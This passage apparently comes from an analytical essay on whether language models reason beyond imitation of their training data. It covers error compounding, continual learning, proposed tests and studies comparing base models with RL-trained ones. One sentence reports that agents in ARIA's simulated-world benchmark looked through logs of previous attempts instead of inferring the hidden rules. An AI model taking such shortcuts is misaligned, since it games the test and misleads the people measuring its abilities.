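| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 37% |

According to the slides, the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The slides also include the condition that errors are independent, which is missing from an earlier version of the slide by LeCun (2024).

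The argument depends heavily on what counts as an error. LeCun pictures all possible texts as a tree, with the correct answers as one part of it. He defines an error as a token that takes the text out of that part, so nothing written later can bring it back. This definition is reasonable for a printed proof, where one false line makes the whole proof invalid. In a chain of thought, though, only the final answer has to be right. A model that writes "17 × 4 is 58" and then "no, 68" hasn't left the correct part of the tree. The error rate in the formula should therefore include only mistakes that can't be corrected later, and that rate may be far below the rate of all mistakes.

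**The same problem in behavior cloning.** The older analysis of cloned drivers and robots, which Foster and colleagues review, reaches a similar result. Suppose a clone slips with probability ε at each step and scores nothing for the rest of the run once it has slipped. Over H steps it will slip about εH times, as long as that number is small, and each slip costs half the run on average:

expected loss ≈ εH × H/2 = εH²/2

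If the clone slips once per 10,000 steps, it loses about half a point over a run of 100 steps and nearly 50 points over a run of 1,000.

The loss is much smaller if a mistake can be corrected. Foster and colleagues define μ as the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an ordinary road, an instructor can steer a drifting car back within seconds, so μ is small. On a cliff road, μ may be as large as the whole remaining journey. In a method called DAgger, the learner drives and the expert marks the right action in each situation the learner gets into. The learner therefore gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which recordings of good driving don't contain. With this method, the loss grows only in proportion to μ × H.

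Pretraining resembles learning from recordings of an expert, because the model reads other people's text and never has to continue from its own errors. Reinforcement learning with a verifier is closer to DAgger, because the model trains on its own attempts, including ones that went wrong partway and still ended with a correct answer. Unlike DAgger, it has no expert to mark each step, so the model gets less information from each attempt.

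Foster and colleagues also found that a log-loss clone's shortfall didn't grow with longer runs of a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. Their results for text were less clear. Rohatgi and colleagues add that, with unlimited computation, another training method could avoid the growth of error they proved for next-token training and keep the factor constant however long the text is.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired.

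The first is doubtful because most tokens are easy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides them into k key tokens, where the text could really go wrong, and the rest, which grammar and context nearly determine:

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If every token in a 500-token answer has an error rate of 1%, the answer is correct 0.7% of the time. If only 10 key tokens have that error rate and the others have a rate of 0.001%, the answer is correct 90% of the time. The odd-looking function in the mathematician's proof would be a key token and the algebra after it would not. The improvement is smaller if the number of key tokens grows as quickly as the text does, as it might in a long calculation.

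Even with LeCun's assumptions, small improvements make a large difference. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the formula for the length H at which a model with step accuracy p succeeds with probability s:

H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a 693-step task half the time, although its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point.

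**Repair.** Miranda's alternative to the third assumption is a process with two states, on track and off track. If a model on track goes off with probability e at each step, and a model off track gets back with probability r, then after n steps

P(on track) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

When r = 0, this formula reduces to LeCun's. With an error rate of 1% and a 10% chance of repair at each step, the probability settles at 91% and stays there however long the run is. With only a 1% chance of repair, it still settles at 50%. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real systems that have a verifier, but reports no results.

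There is evidence that repair can work. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) took a trained model to points just before it had made a mistake. When the model simply continued with its most probable tokens, it completed the text correctly 33% of the time. When the researchers deleted tokens first and then let it sample again, the results were:

| Tokens deleted | Correct completions |
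|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 79% |

Going back one token hardly helped, so the model had usually gone wrong some way before the visible mistake. The researchers chose where to go back in this test, but a small trained verifier was also very effective at finding places to go back to.

Models are less reliable when they have to judge their own work without help. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models reviewed and corrected their answers over several rounds, and they correctly judged whether an answer was right 70–87% of the time. In later rounds they flagged more of the wrong answers but got worse at recognizing the right answers still under review. Overall they fixed more answers than they broke, but a model that can't tell when to leave a correct answer alone will still waste much of its extra time.

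Some work is also hard to check partway through. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that a checker that corrects the text at intervals stops early errors from affecting everything after them, provided errors show up close to where they occur. In a poem, whether a word is right depends on the rhyme scheme, theme and tone of the whole, so a checker that sees only the beginning can't correct much.

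**Long runs in 2026.** Nvidia's chains of up to 64,000 tokens make a constant error rate of 1% per token impossible to believe, because the chance of a correct full-length chain would be about 1 in 10²⁷⁹. To succeed half the time, a model would need fewer than one fatal error in 92,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks, which are longer still. LeCun's prediction has failed for work of this kind, where a program can check the result.

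The pattern of failures doesn't fit the formula either. On METR's tasks of similar length, GPT-5 usually succeeded every time or failed every time. If every token carried the same independent risk of error, most of those tasks would have middling success rates. The outcome evidently depended heavily on the task itself, and less on bad luck along the way.

These long runs don't show how much of the improvement comes from making fewer errors and how much from correcting them. Some of the correction comes from outside the model. Tests and error messages expose mistakes, and at OpenAI people often had to step in during the longer tasks.

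### Learning that lasts

The copied mathematician learned for a thousand years, but a language model's parameters stay fixed during use. They change only when the company trains a new version, as Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains.

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that no amount of thinking within one context makes up for this. By continual learning, Byrnes means lasting changes to a system's parameters that let it build new knowledge on top of old, as a person does over a 20-year career. Byrnes imagines sealing a large group of human geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of a hundred years, and says we would open it to find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. If millions of language models were sealed in for thousands of years instead, Byrnes expects they would make no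 comparable progress, however long their context windows were.

Byrnes argues that a real model can imitate what a learner is able to do at a given time, but not a long process of learning. Suppose a transformer watches a game-playing program improve through a million rounds of practice, and then has to continue in its place with fixed parameters. It may play as well as the program did at the end, but to keep improving, its temporary internal states would have to reproduce the effects of millions of further parameter changes in the program. Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, and that real models can imitate a few steps of learning. Similarly, Byrnes thinks a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying a known subject, but not the process by which Joe would develop a subject that doesn't exist yet.

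Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and asking it hard questions that go beyond the books. The ideas build on one another, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. The model would have to make sense of all this from scratch on each forward pass, in a fixed number of layers. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the next pass would have to make sense of them from scratch too, just like the textbooks. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, and notes that nobody has run the experiment.

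In the longest reply in the comments, one commenter argues that written reasoning removes this limit. A model can work out an idea over many passes and write a short explanation in terms it already understands. Its early layers can then read the explanation and build on it. The network also stores the internal states it computed for earlier tokens and uses them in later passes, so the commenter thinks they can serve much the same purpose as updated parameters. Current models may be bad at writing such explanations, but reinforcement learning could train them to write better ones. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a network with no prior exposure to linear algebra.

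In the cup game, notes on the ball's position do carry serial work forward, but the network already knows what "place 4" means. A new concept has to be explained in terms of older ones, which takes time. If each explanation relies on three ideas from the level below, explaining an idea ten levels up in full takes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, explanations. The network can reduce this number by reusing results from its notes, and a person reduces it by getting used to the ideas. So Byrnes's argument seems to show that the time needed to work with new concepts through notes could grow very quickly, but not that doing so is impossible.

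Context length is a more immediate limit. Another commenter estimated that someone who talks for a living, such as a teacher, speaks about 10 million tokens a year. A context window of 256,000 tokens would hold about nine days of that speech. A thousand years of thought would have to pass through a very long series of summaries.

One commenter reported training a small network to imitate a method for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The network had seen runs of only 50 steps but continued to improve up to the 100th. So an imitator kept learning beyond its examples, though the method is simple enough to need only a running record for each machine. Another commenter pointed out that a skeptic could have made the same argument ten years ago about programming tasks that take a person eight hours, since these require navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a person who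 had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. If so, METR's long tasks are no evidence either way, and the linear algebra test would be much more informative.

AI companies already train models on their successful attempts, which puts some of what the models work out back into their parameters. One commenter suggested treating a series of models as the learner, with each release as one large step. Byrnes doubts that this process could run for long in a sealed box, because models trained on their own conclusions would become more confident in their mistakes, and the next round of training would build on those mistakes. In mathematics, a proof checker inside the box would catch them. Byrnes objects that people did mathematics for centuries without a proof checker, but a model could still use one. If the process did work, Byrnes would credit the training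 code that keeps updating the parameters, not imitation.

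## What observations would tell the two accounts apart

Byrnes predicts what a model would fail at in the linear algebra experiment, so running the experiment could prove the prediction wrong. Most statements of the imitation and added-computation accounts are harder to test because their main terms can be interpreted to fit any result.

### Making each account testable

A defender of the imitation account can say that a new proof relies on numbers, symbols and rules of logic that people invented. This is true of any proof a person could read, so no proof could count against the imitation account. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), which argues that language models can't generate scientific data from beyond their training distribution, defines the boundary more strictly, as the set of input-output pairs with a probability above zero in the training data. Read literally, this includes only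 pairs that occur in the data, so a model would cross the boundary by adding two unfamiliar 30-digit numbers. But the paper also includes "typical continuations" of the training text in what a model has learned, and it's hard to say beforehand what wouldn't count as one.

The added-computation account becomes just as empty if "beyond imitation" means any sentence that isn't in the training data, since a model can easily produce new sentences that are false. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, divide possible statements into those in the data, a "frontier" of candidates that the data make plausible without settling, and the rest, which are nearly all false. A discovery is a true statement on the frontier. If γ is the average probability that the frontier statements a model produces are true, then

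expected discoveries / expected false frontier statements = γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.2, a model makes four false guesses for every discovery, so a fair test has to count both.

The following versions of the two accounts do forbid something:

- Imitation: more thinking time can't take a model past the level that averaging and pooling its sources already gives. Training with a verifier makes correct answers more frequent, but it doesn't add problems that the base model fails in, say, 10,000 attempts.
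- Added computation: on problems that need many serial steps, a model with fixed parameters solves more as it takes more steps, including some beyond the reach of averaging and pooling. It needs the intermediate results, so extra passes over meaningless text don't help as much.

The view that a model reaches new results through many copied steps is compatible with the added-computation version, and most of the tests below can't refute it.

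Other researchers put the limit elsewhere. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) accepts that a language model could plausibly derive theorems from Einstein's assumptions but argues that it couldn't arrive at the assumptions themselves. Refuting this would take a fruitful new set of premises from a model, not just a new theorem. Samiei and colleagues define reasoning ability as continued success on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training example. For instance, a model trained only on Roman numerals like IV and XX would have to read LXXXIX. No general method can find the simplest solution to a problem, so in practice researchers measure complexity by counting the steps in a solution. The pupil who divides a 40-digit number would also pass this test, so passing it shows that a model can extend a method but not that it has found a new one.

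### Six tests and their predictions

| Test | Imitation account | Added-computation account | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vary thinking time with fixed parameters | Gains stop at the level of averaged and pooled sources | Gains continue past it, and long chains beat many short ones on serial problems | Settings that barely change the length; unequal computation |
| 2. Sample a base model many times and compare its reinforcement-trained version | The base model eventually solves everything the trained one does | The trained model solves some problems the base model never does | Lucky guesses; losses that hide gains |
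| 3. Limit the training record by date or skill | No results beyond what the people in the record could do | Some results beyond it, and more with more time | Leaks; poor-quality old text |
| 4. Replace or corrupt the written reasoning | The answer stays the same if the model copies only the look of reasoning, and changes if it copies useful steps | The answer changes to fit the altered step | Repairs; problems that need no written steps |
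| 5. Use a domain with a verifier but few human concepts | Success collapses where familiar ideas don't apply | Success grows with time and checked attempts | Rules that resemble known ones; old answers left within reach |
| 6. Compare how models and people spread their time | Length follows what people find hard | Length follows what the model finds hard | Longer questions take everyone longer |

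### Thinking time and repeated sampling

In the thinking-time test, the level at which the curve stops rising is more informative than the rise itself. The rise is only weak evidence for either account, because a pure imitator also does better at the cup game when it can write.

Researchers also need to confirm that they changed the thinking time. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) divide a model's average number of reasoning tokens at high effort by the average at low effort. On arithmetic the ratio was about 1, so an unchanged score would not show whether more thinking time helps.

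The comparison must also be fair in total computation. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compares one long chain with many short answers and counts all tokens on both sides. If a verifier picks out the right short answer, the long chains should get one too. Otherwise the experiment can't separate the benefit of serial steps from the benefit of the verifier.

For repeated sampling, researchers usually draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k with the formula that *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) sets out:

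pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 100, the estimated pass@10 is 19%.

At large k, guessing is a serious problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses values of k such as 128 and 1,024. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the American competition AIME, blind guessing gives a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. The researchers therefore checked some of the written reasoning by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if the reasoning is also correct.

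*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's answers are correct. At τ = 5%, a guesser with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right and a base model that properly solves a problem once in a thousand attempts both score practically nothing. The imitation account says the trained model's ability comes from such rare proper solutions, so checking the reasoning suits this test better than Cover@τ.

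The total score can also hide gains that contradict the imitation account. Suppose reinforcement learning makes a model lose ten problems that the base model solved occasionally, and gain five that it never solved. The total falls by five, even though the imitation account rules out those five gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how well the base model did on them, from easily solved to out of reach, which would reveal such gains. Researchers also need to fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, a defender of the imitation account could always ask for more, and with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution.

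### Limiting what the model has read

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It repeats a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can rediscover known breakthroughs. Success on such a test would refute only the claim that models are limited to what people had already written down. If a model made a discovery that took people several more decades, that would be better evidence that it can do more than people could.

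Leaks are hard to prevent. An old book may have a modern introduction, and files may have the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. If nothing has leaked, the model should assign lower probability to descriptions of events after the cutoff than to descriptions of earlier ones, and it shouldn't be able to supply the later events when asked. Later training can also introduce modern information, since Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers.

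A failure could also mislead, because it might come from poorly transcribed training text. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. To help separate the effects of the old text from those of the network, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same design, trained on web text. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff date, because the twin's text is also cleaner and covers different subjects.

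A cheaper test uses an existing model and disguises the question. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) restates known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but a model that has read the solution may still recognize the problem. *InquiTree* (2026) instead uses papers published after a model's training cutoff, though it has to estimate that date for some models. A later paper may also contain little that didn't follow from earlier ones.

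Uzunoglu and colleagues also use later results, asking for chemical formulas or DNA changes with specified properties and counting only exact matches. They also vary the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. In a random sample, that share estimates the chance that the next fact will be new. If discoveries rise and fall with it, which a test on one finished model couldn't show, then the training data still governs what a model finds, even when the findings are new. That would support part of the imitation account's claim about sources.

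### Altered reasoning and invented worlds

*Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's accuracy with its reasoning removed and with reasoning of several lengths. Removing the reasoning can show whether a model needs it, but not what the model uses it for.

Changing a single step is more informative. In the game with eight cup swaps, the ball is in place 4 after the fourth swap and ends in place 2. Suppose a researcher changes the fourth note to "2" and lets the model continue. Following the remaining swaps from there leads to place 1, so a model that answers "1" is relying on its notes. If the model still answers "2", it may not have used the notes, or it may have corrected the mistake by starting again. The text it writes after the change should help to show which.

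Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to reword the notes without changing the positions. This shouldn't change the answer, and if it does, the model may just handle unfamiliar text badly. The second is to use a problem too long to solve in a single pass. Even with both controls, an answer that changes when the positions do would show only that the written steps matter, because an imitator that copies useful human steps would depend on them too.

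Invented worlds can test models where human concepts may not help. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency asks whether AI scientists can infer new rules or only derive consequences of what they have seen. The agents run experiments in a simulator whose rules are hidden from them. But people designed those rules, and knowledge of physics would still help an agent discover a law that differs only slightly from gravity. To test how much such knowledge matters, a designer could make a series of worlds that are less and less like ours but need equally long solutions. The imitation account predicts that success will fall steeply along the series, while the added-computation account predicts that extra computation time will make up much of the loss.

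ARIA (2026) reports that some agents initially looked through logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules. For one of its two benchmarks, the paper gives the best of three runs in each world. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs would succeed at least once in three about 66% of the time, so these scores shouldn't be compared with a person's single attempt.

### How people and models divide their time

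A study at MIT's McGovern Institute, described by MIT News, compared the number of tokens models use on problems with the time people take. Both accounts predict some agreement, because many problems are hard for both people and models. Problems that are harder for one than the other are useful for telling the accounts apart. For example, counting the letters in a long word is easy for a person but awkward for a model that reads tokens, so a model that only copied human habits would spend too little time on it.

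Question length can produce agreement by itself. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), length had a correlation of 0.669 with people's response times, and the researchers removed its effect before comparing people with models. For tokens t, human time h and length q, the adjusted correlation is

r(t, h | q) = [r(t, h) − r(t, q) r(h, q)] / √[(1 − r(t, q)²)(1 − r(h, q)²)]

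If tokens and times had a correlation of 0.6, and tokens and length one of 0.7, the adjusted figure would be only 0.25.

The comparison should include a model without reinforcement learning, because ordinary models prompted to show their steps also write more on harder problems, by a similar proportion (*Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, 2025).

### A chess experiment in full

Chess allows a cleaner experiment than most subjects because the rules determine who won, and people and programs can be rated on the same scale. The design below extends Zhang and colleagues' rating-cap experiment.

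The training data would contain only games between people rated below 1500. Averaging out errors gave no improvement at that cap, so a gain from extra time would be easier to interpret. The researchers should remove games by players caught using engines and games from new accounts, since a strong player can have a low rating for a while after opening one. They should train the network from scratch, because a general language model has been trained on chess books and probably engine games.

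Researchers also need to know that the network is large enough to play better. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a 270-million-parameter network from Google DeepMind that learned from a chess engine's judgments and reached grandmaster level without search. If an identical network trained on engine judgments plays far above 1500, a plateau in the human-trained network can't be due to its size.

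The baseline is a single pass at a temperature close to zero. The researchers would then add thinking time in three ways:

- Voting: sample many moves and play the most common one.
- Repeated layers: build the network so that its layers can repeat, train it only to predict human moves, and vary the number of repetitions.
- Practice games: for each candidate move, have the network play both sides to the end many times, and choose the move that wins most often.

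Only the practice games select moves by their results. No separate experiment is needed to find the limit of voting, because with enough samples it picks the same move as the baseline. Voting is still a useful control if the program plays all the practice games and then ignores who won, because both methods then use the same amount of computation.

Practice games should improve play gradually. Suppose one move wins 55% of practice games and another wins 50%. With 16 games for each move, the program would choose the better one about 61% of the time, and with 800 games for each, about 98%. The improvement may stop early, because a move that beats weak players may fail against a strong one.

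The researchers would plot rating against computation per move for each method. These are the main possibilities:

| Repeated layers | Practice games | What the curves would favor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | The imitation account |
| Rises, then stops near 1500 | Stops near 1500 | The imitation account: the network has caught up with players who had time to think |
| Flat | Rises well above 1500 | Selection by results; extra time alone adds little |
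| Rises well above 1500 | Rises at least as far | The added-computation account in its strong form |

If play improves with repeated layers, better averaging could still be the reason. A single pass may predict human moves imperfectly, and more repetitions may only make the network better at finding the majority's choice. The researchers can check this in positions where most players make the same mistake. Some positions, mainly in openings and endgames, occur in the record more than 100 times, and Stockfish can identify those in which the most popular move is bad. Better averaging would make the network play that move more reliably. If more repetitions make it choose a good move instead, averaging can't be the reason.

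After measuring these curves, the researchers could train the network on games it had won and repeat the experiment. This would separate the effect of selection during play from the effect of selection during training. If the retrained network plays better in a single pass but gains no more from extra time than before, training has improved its moves but not its use of extra time.

All versions should choose from the same list of legal moves. Zhang and colleagues counted a game as lost if a network produced no legal move in five tries, so extra computation could raise a rating just by preventing forfeits. They also rated each network on only 300 games, which leaves a margin of error of about 40 rating points either way, even against evenly matched opponents and ignoring draws. Halving that margin would take four times as many games.

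### Problems that affect all six tests

Contaminated test data can favor either account. If a base model has seen the solutions, it may recall them after enough attempts, and reinforcement learning will seem to have added little. Recall also needs hardly any thinking time, so it flattens the curve in the thinking-time test. But if a discovery has leaked into the training data of a model with an early cutoff, the model will seem to have made the discovery itself.

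A "base" model may already owe part of its ability to reinforcement learning, because its developer may have included reasoning chains distilled from other models in mid-training. Distillation can also copy the appearance of long reasoning without its timing. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 in the original models to 0.34 in the distilled ones.

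Outsiders often can't check for either problem, because most companies don't publish their training data. Vankov and colleagues suggest that reasoning models write more on hard problems because their training data paired those problems with long demonstrations, but testing this requires the data. Models with fully public data are better for these experiments, although they are weaker than the leading ones and may lack the abilities in dispute.

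Finally, a small number of samples can make a rare ability look like a missing one. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 failures, that limit is about 0.3%. A model with that success rate would solve the problem about 30 times in 10,000 attempts, on average.

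## Where the ability to reason at length comes from

Since 2025, researchers have used the repeated-sampling test several times to study whether reinforcement learning creates the ability to reason at length or makes an existing ability more reliable. They give a base model and its reinforcement-trained version the same problems and many attempts at each. Most of the tests use small open models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the companies with the leading models rarely release their base versions.

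### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known comparison, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, along with versions trained with reinforcement learning. Each attempt could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

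With one attempt per problem, the trained versions did better than the base models, in one case by nearly 30%. The base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, then did better on every benchmark. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, than its trained version.

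An invented example shows how a base model can overtake a trained one when both get more attempts. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises that chance to 90% on 60 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 problems on average and the base model solves 5. But the trained model can never solve more than 60, and the base model's average passes that at 18 attempts per problem.

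Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The base model solved 25 problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them it wrote at least one correct chain of reasoning. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. Guessing hardly ever works in programming, where an answer has to pass every test, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too.

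The researchers also measured the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' chains. They concluded that the base models could already have written these chains, so training had added no new reasoning. This evidence is weaker than the sampling results because perplexity, the measure they used, is based on an average over tokens. Suppose a chain of 10,000 tokens depends on a single idea, introduced by a token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million. That token has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average loss by only 0.0014. The perplexity would be ordinary, even though the base model would almost never have written the chain.

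Longer training strengthened the pattern in their experiments: success on the first attempt kept rising, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. However, distilled models, which learned from a stronger model's reasoning chains, could solve problems that their own base models could not.

Other researchers dispute how correct answers should be counted. The 2025 study that accepts an answer only when its reasoning is also correct found that trained models kept their lead over base models on competition problems, however many attempts each was given. Grading only the final answer gives credit for some guesses, and base models guess more often than trained ones.

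Larger base models can also solve hard problems occasionally. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes sampling base models many times without worked examples, since examples can limit how long a model reasons. The method worked for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and an Nvidia model with 120 billion, although correct answers were infrequent. But some of this success may come from distilled reasoning chains used in mid-training.

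### Problems that the starting model never solves

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia report the opposite result for some tasks. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems on which, by their account, the starting model failed however many attempts it had. It improved most on tasks where the starting model did worst. On some mathematics tasks where the starting model was already strong, the trained model covered fewer problems, as in Yue's results.

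Steven Byrnes points out in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that the paper's graphs stop at 256 attempts. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of just over 1%. The starting model had also learned from the reasoning chains of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, so the experiment compares two amounts of reinforcement learning rather than comparing reinforcement learning with training on human text.

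Byrnes also doubts that training has given a model a new way to solve a problem if it has only made each step more likely to be right, even when the starting model would have failed a million times. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is more than anyone could run. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 36% of the time, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36.

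That is a reasonable description of the steps, but it is a poor defense of the testable version of the imitation account, which predicts that training with a verifier won't enable a model to solve any problem that the base model fails in 10,000 attempts. In Byrnes's own example, training does enable the model to solve such a problem, even though it already knew every step. People can therefore agree on the measurements and still dispute whether training "creates" reasoning, because one side is counting steps and the other is counting solved problems.

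Reinforcement learning can't directly teach a model to solve such a problem, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A curriculum that starts with easier problems can get around this. If the model gets each step right 10% of the time, it solves a two-step problem once in 100 attempts, which is enough for learning to begin. Once practice raises the per-step rate to 50%, it solves five-step problems about 3% of the time, and at 80% it solves the 20-step problem about once in 87 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this kind of training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The arithmetic assumes that skill at short problems carries over to long ones, which will be more true in some subjects than in others.

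Another approach tries to stop the model from settling too early on whatever has worked so far. Language models that act in simple test environments often do this, and can leave about half of the possible actions untried. An exploration bonus pays the model extra for unusual attempts. One simple form is

score = 1/0 for pass or fail + β/√N, for attempts that pass

where N is the number of attempts in the group that used the same approach, and the designer chooses β. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem pass, 15 by one approach and one by another. Without a bonus every score is 1 and the model learns nothing. With β = 0.5, the common approach scores 1.13 and the rare one 1.5, so training makes the rare approach more likely. This could prevent much of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. It can't reward an approach that the model has never tried, so a bonus works best when the starting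 model already has some variety.

### Existing moves and when to use them

If the base model can already produce the steps, we should be able to get better reasoning from it without reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by changing only the method of sampling from the model. Their method resembles lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers.

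For example, suppose a model starts an answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, six endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 10%. After B, the model always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities one token at a time, which raises the chance of A to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers instead raises the chance of B to 73%, because it favors a first word that leads to one likely answer over one that leads to many less likely answers.

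There are too many possible answers to list, so the program starts with one, has the model rewrite part of it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the probabilities. It uses no verifier and changes no parameters. Karan and Du report that a single answer obtained this way is about as good as one from a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes better. Their result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning put the reasoning in the model. It also supports part of the added-computation account, since the improvement came from using more computation on a model trained to predict text.

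The method will fail where the most probable answers contain a shared misconception, because it has no other evidence about what is right. Follow-up work still uses small models. For instance, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the extra sampling on uncertain parts of the answer and tests this approach on two 7-billion-parameter models and a small Phi model.

Byrnes cites an even simpler procedure. Researchers took a base model that had not gone through reinforcement learning and made multiple versions of it by randomly changing its parameters. They then combined the versions' answers by vote. The results were comparable to those of a model trained with reinforcement learning. If random changes can do this, the parameters that produce good reasoning must be close to those of the base model.

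Byrnes cites an interpretability paper (a study of what happens inside a network) co-written by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. It concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to coordinate mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. During long reasoning, a model can continue, go back, reexamine an assumption or switch strategies. It has learned how to do all of these from human text, but not when each is useful.

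Constantin Venhoff, Nanda and colleagues tested this kind of claim in 2025 without changing a base model's parameters. They found internal patterns associated with particular reasoning moves, such as backtracking, and added them to the base model's internal state where a trained reasoning model would have made those moves. This closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models on mathematics benchmarks, with changes at only 12% of the tokens. The base model could carry out the moves, but it relied on the trained model to choose which to make and when.

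On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly teaches control, or when to use each reasoning step, and imitation explains this part of reasoning worst. The claim about where the ability comes from can therefore be right about the steps themselves even if it is wrong about how a model learns when to use them.

### Byrnes's case for imitation

Byrnes grants that reinforcement learning matters, but argues that imitation explains far more of what language models can do. People overlook this, Byrnes claims, because the newer method gets so much attention.

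One argument concerns how much a model can learn from a given amount of computation. In pretraining, every token of text supplies a target. With a vocabulary of 130,000, a token can carry up to 17 bits of information, although a predictable one carries much less. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a whole attempt produces only a pass or a fail. If the attempt passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

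H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of passing | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |

An attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and an agent's attempt can run much longer. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning now yields about a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. A model that practiced on month-long projects would get one bit of information a month. Ord warns that these figures are upper limits and that models may learn less. For example, a model learns nothing useful from many of the tokens in repetitive web text.

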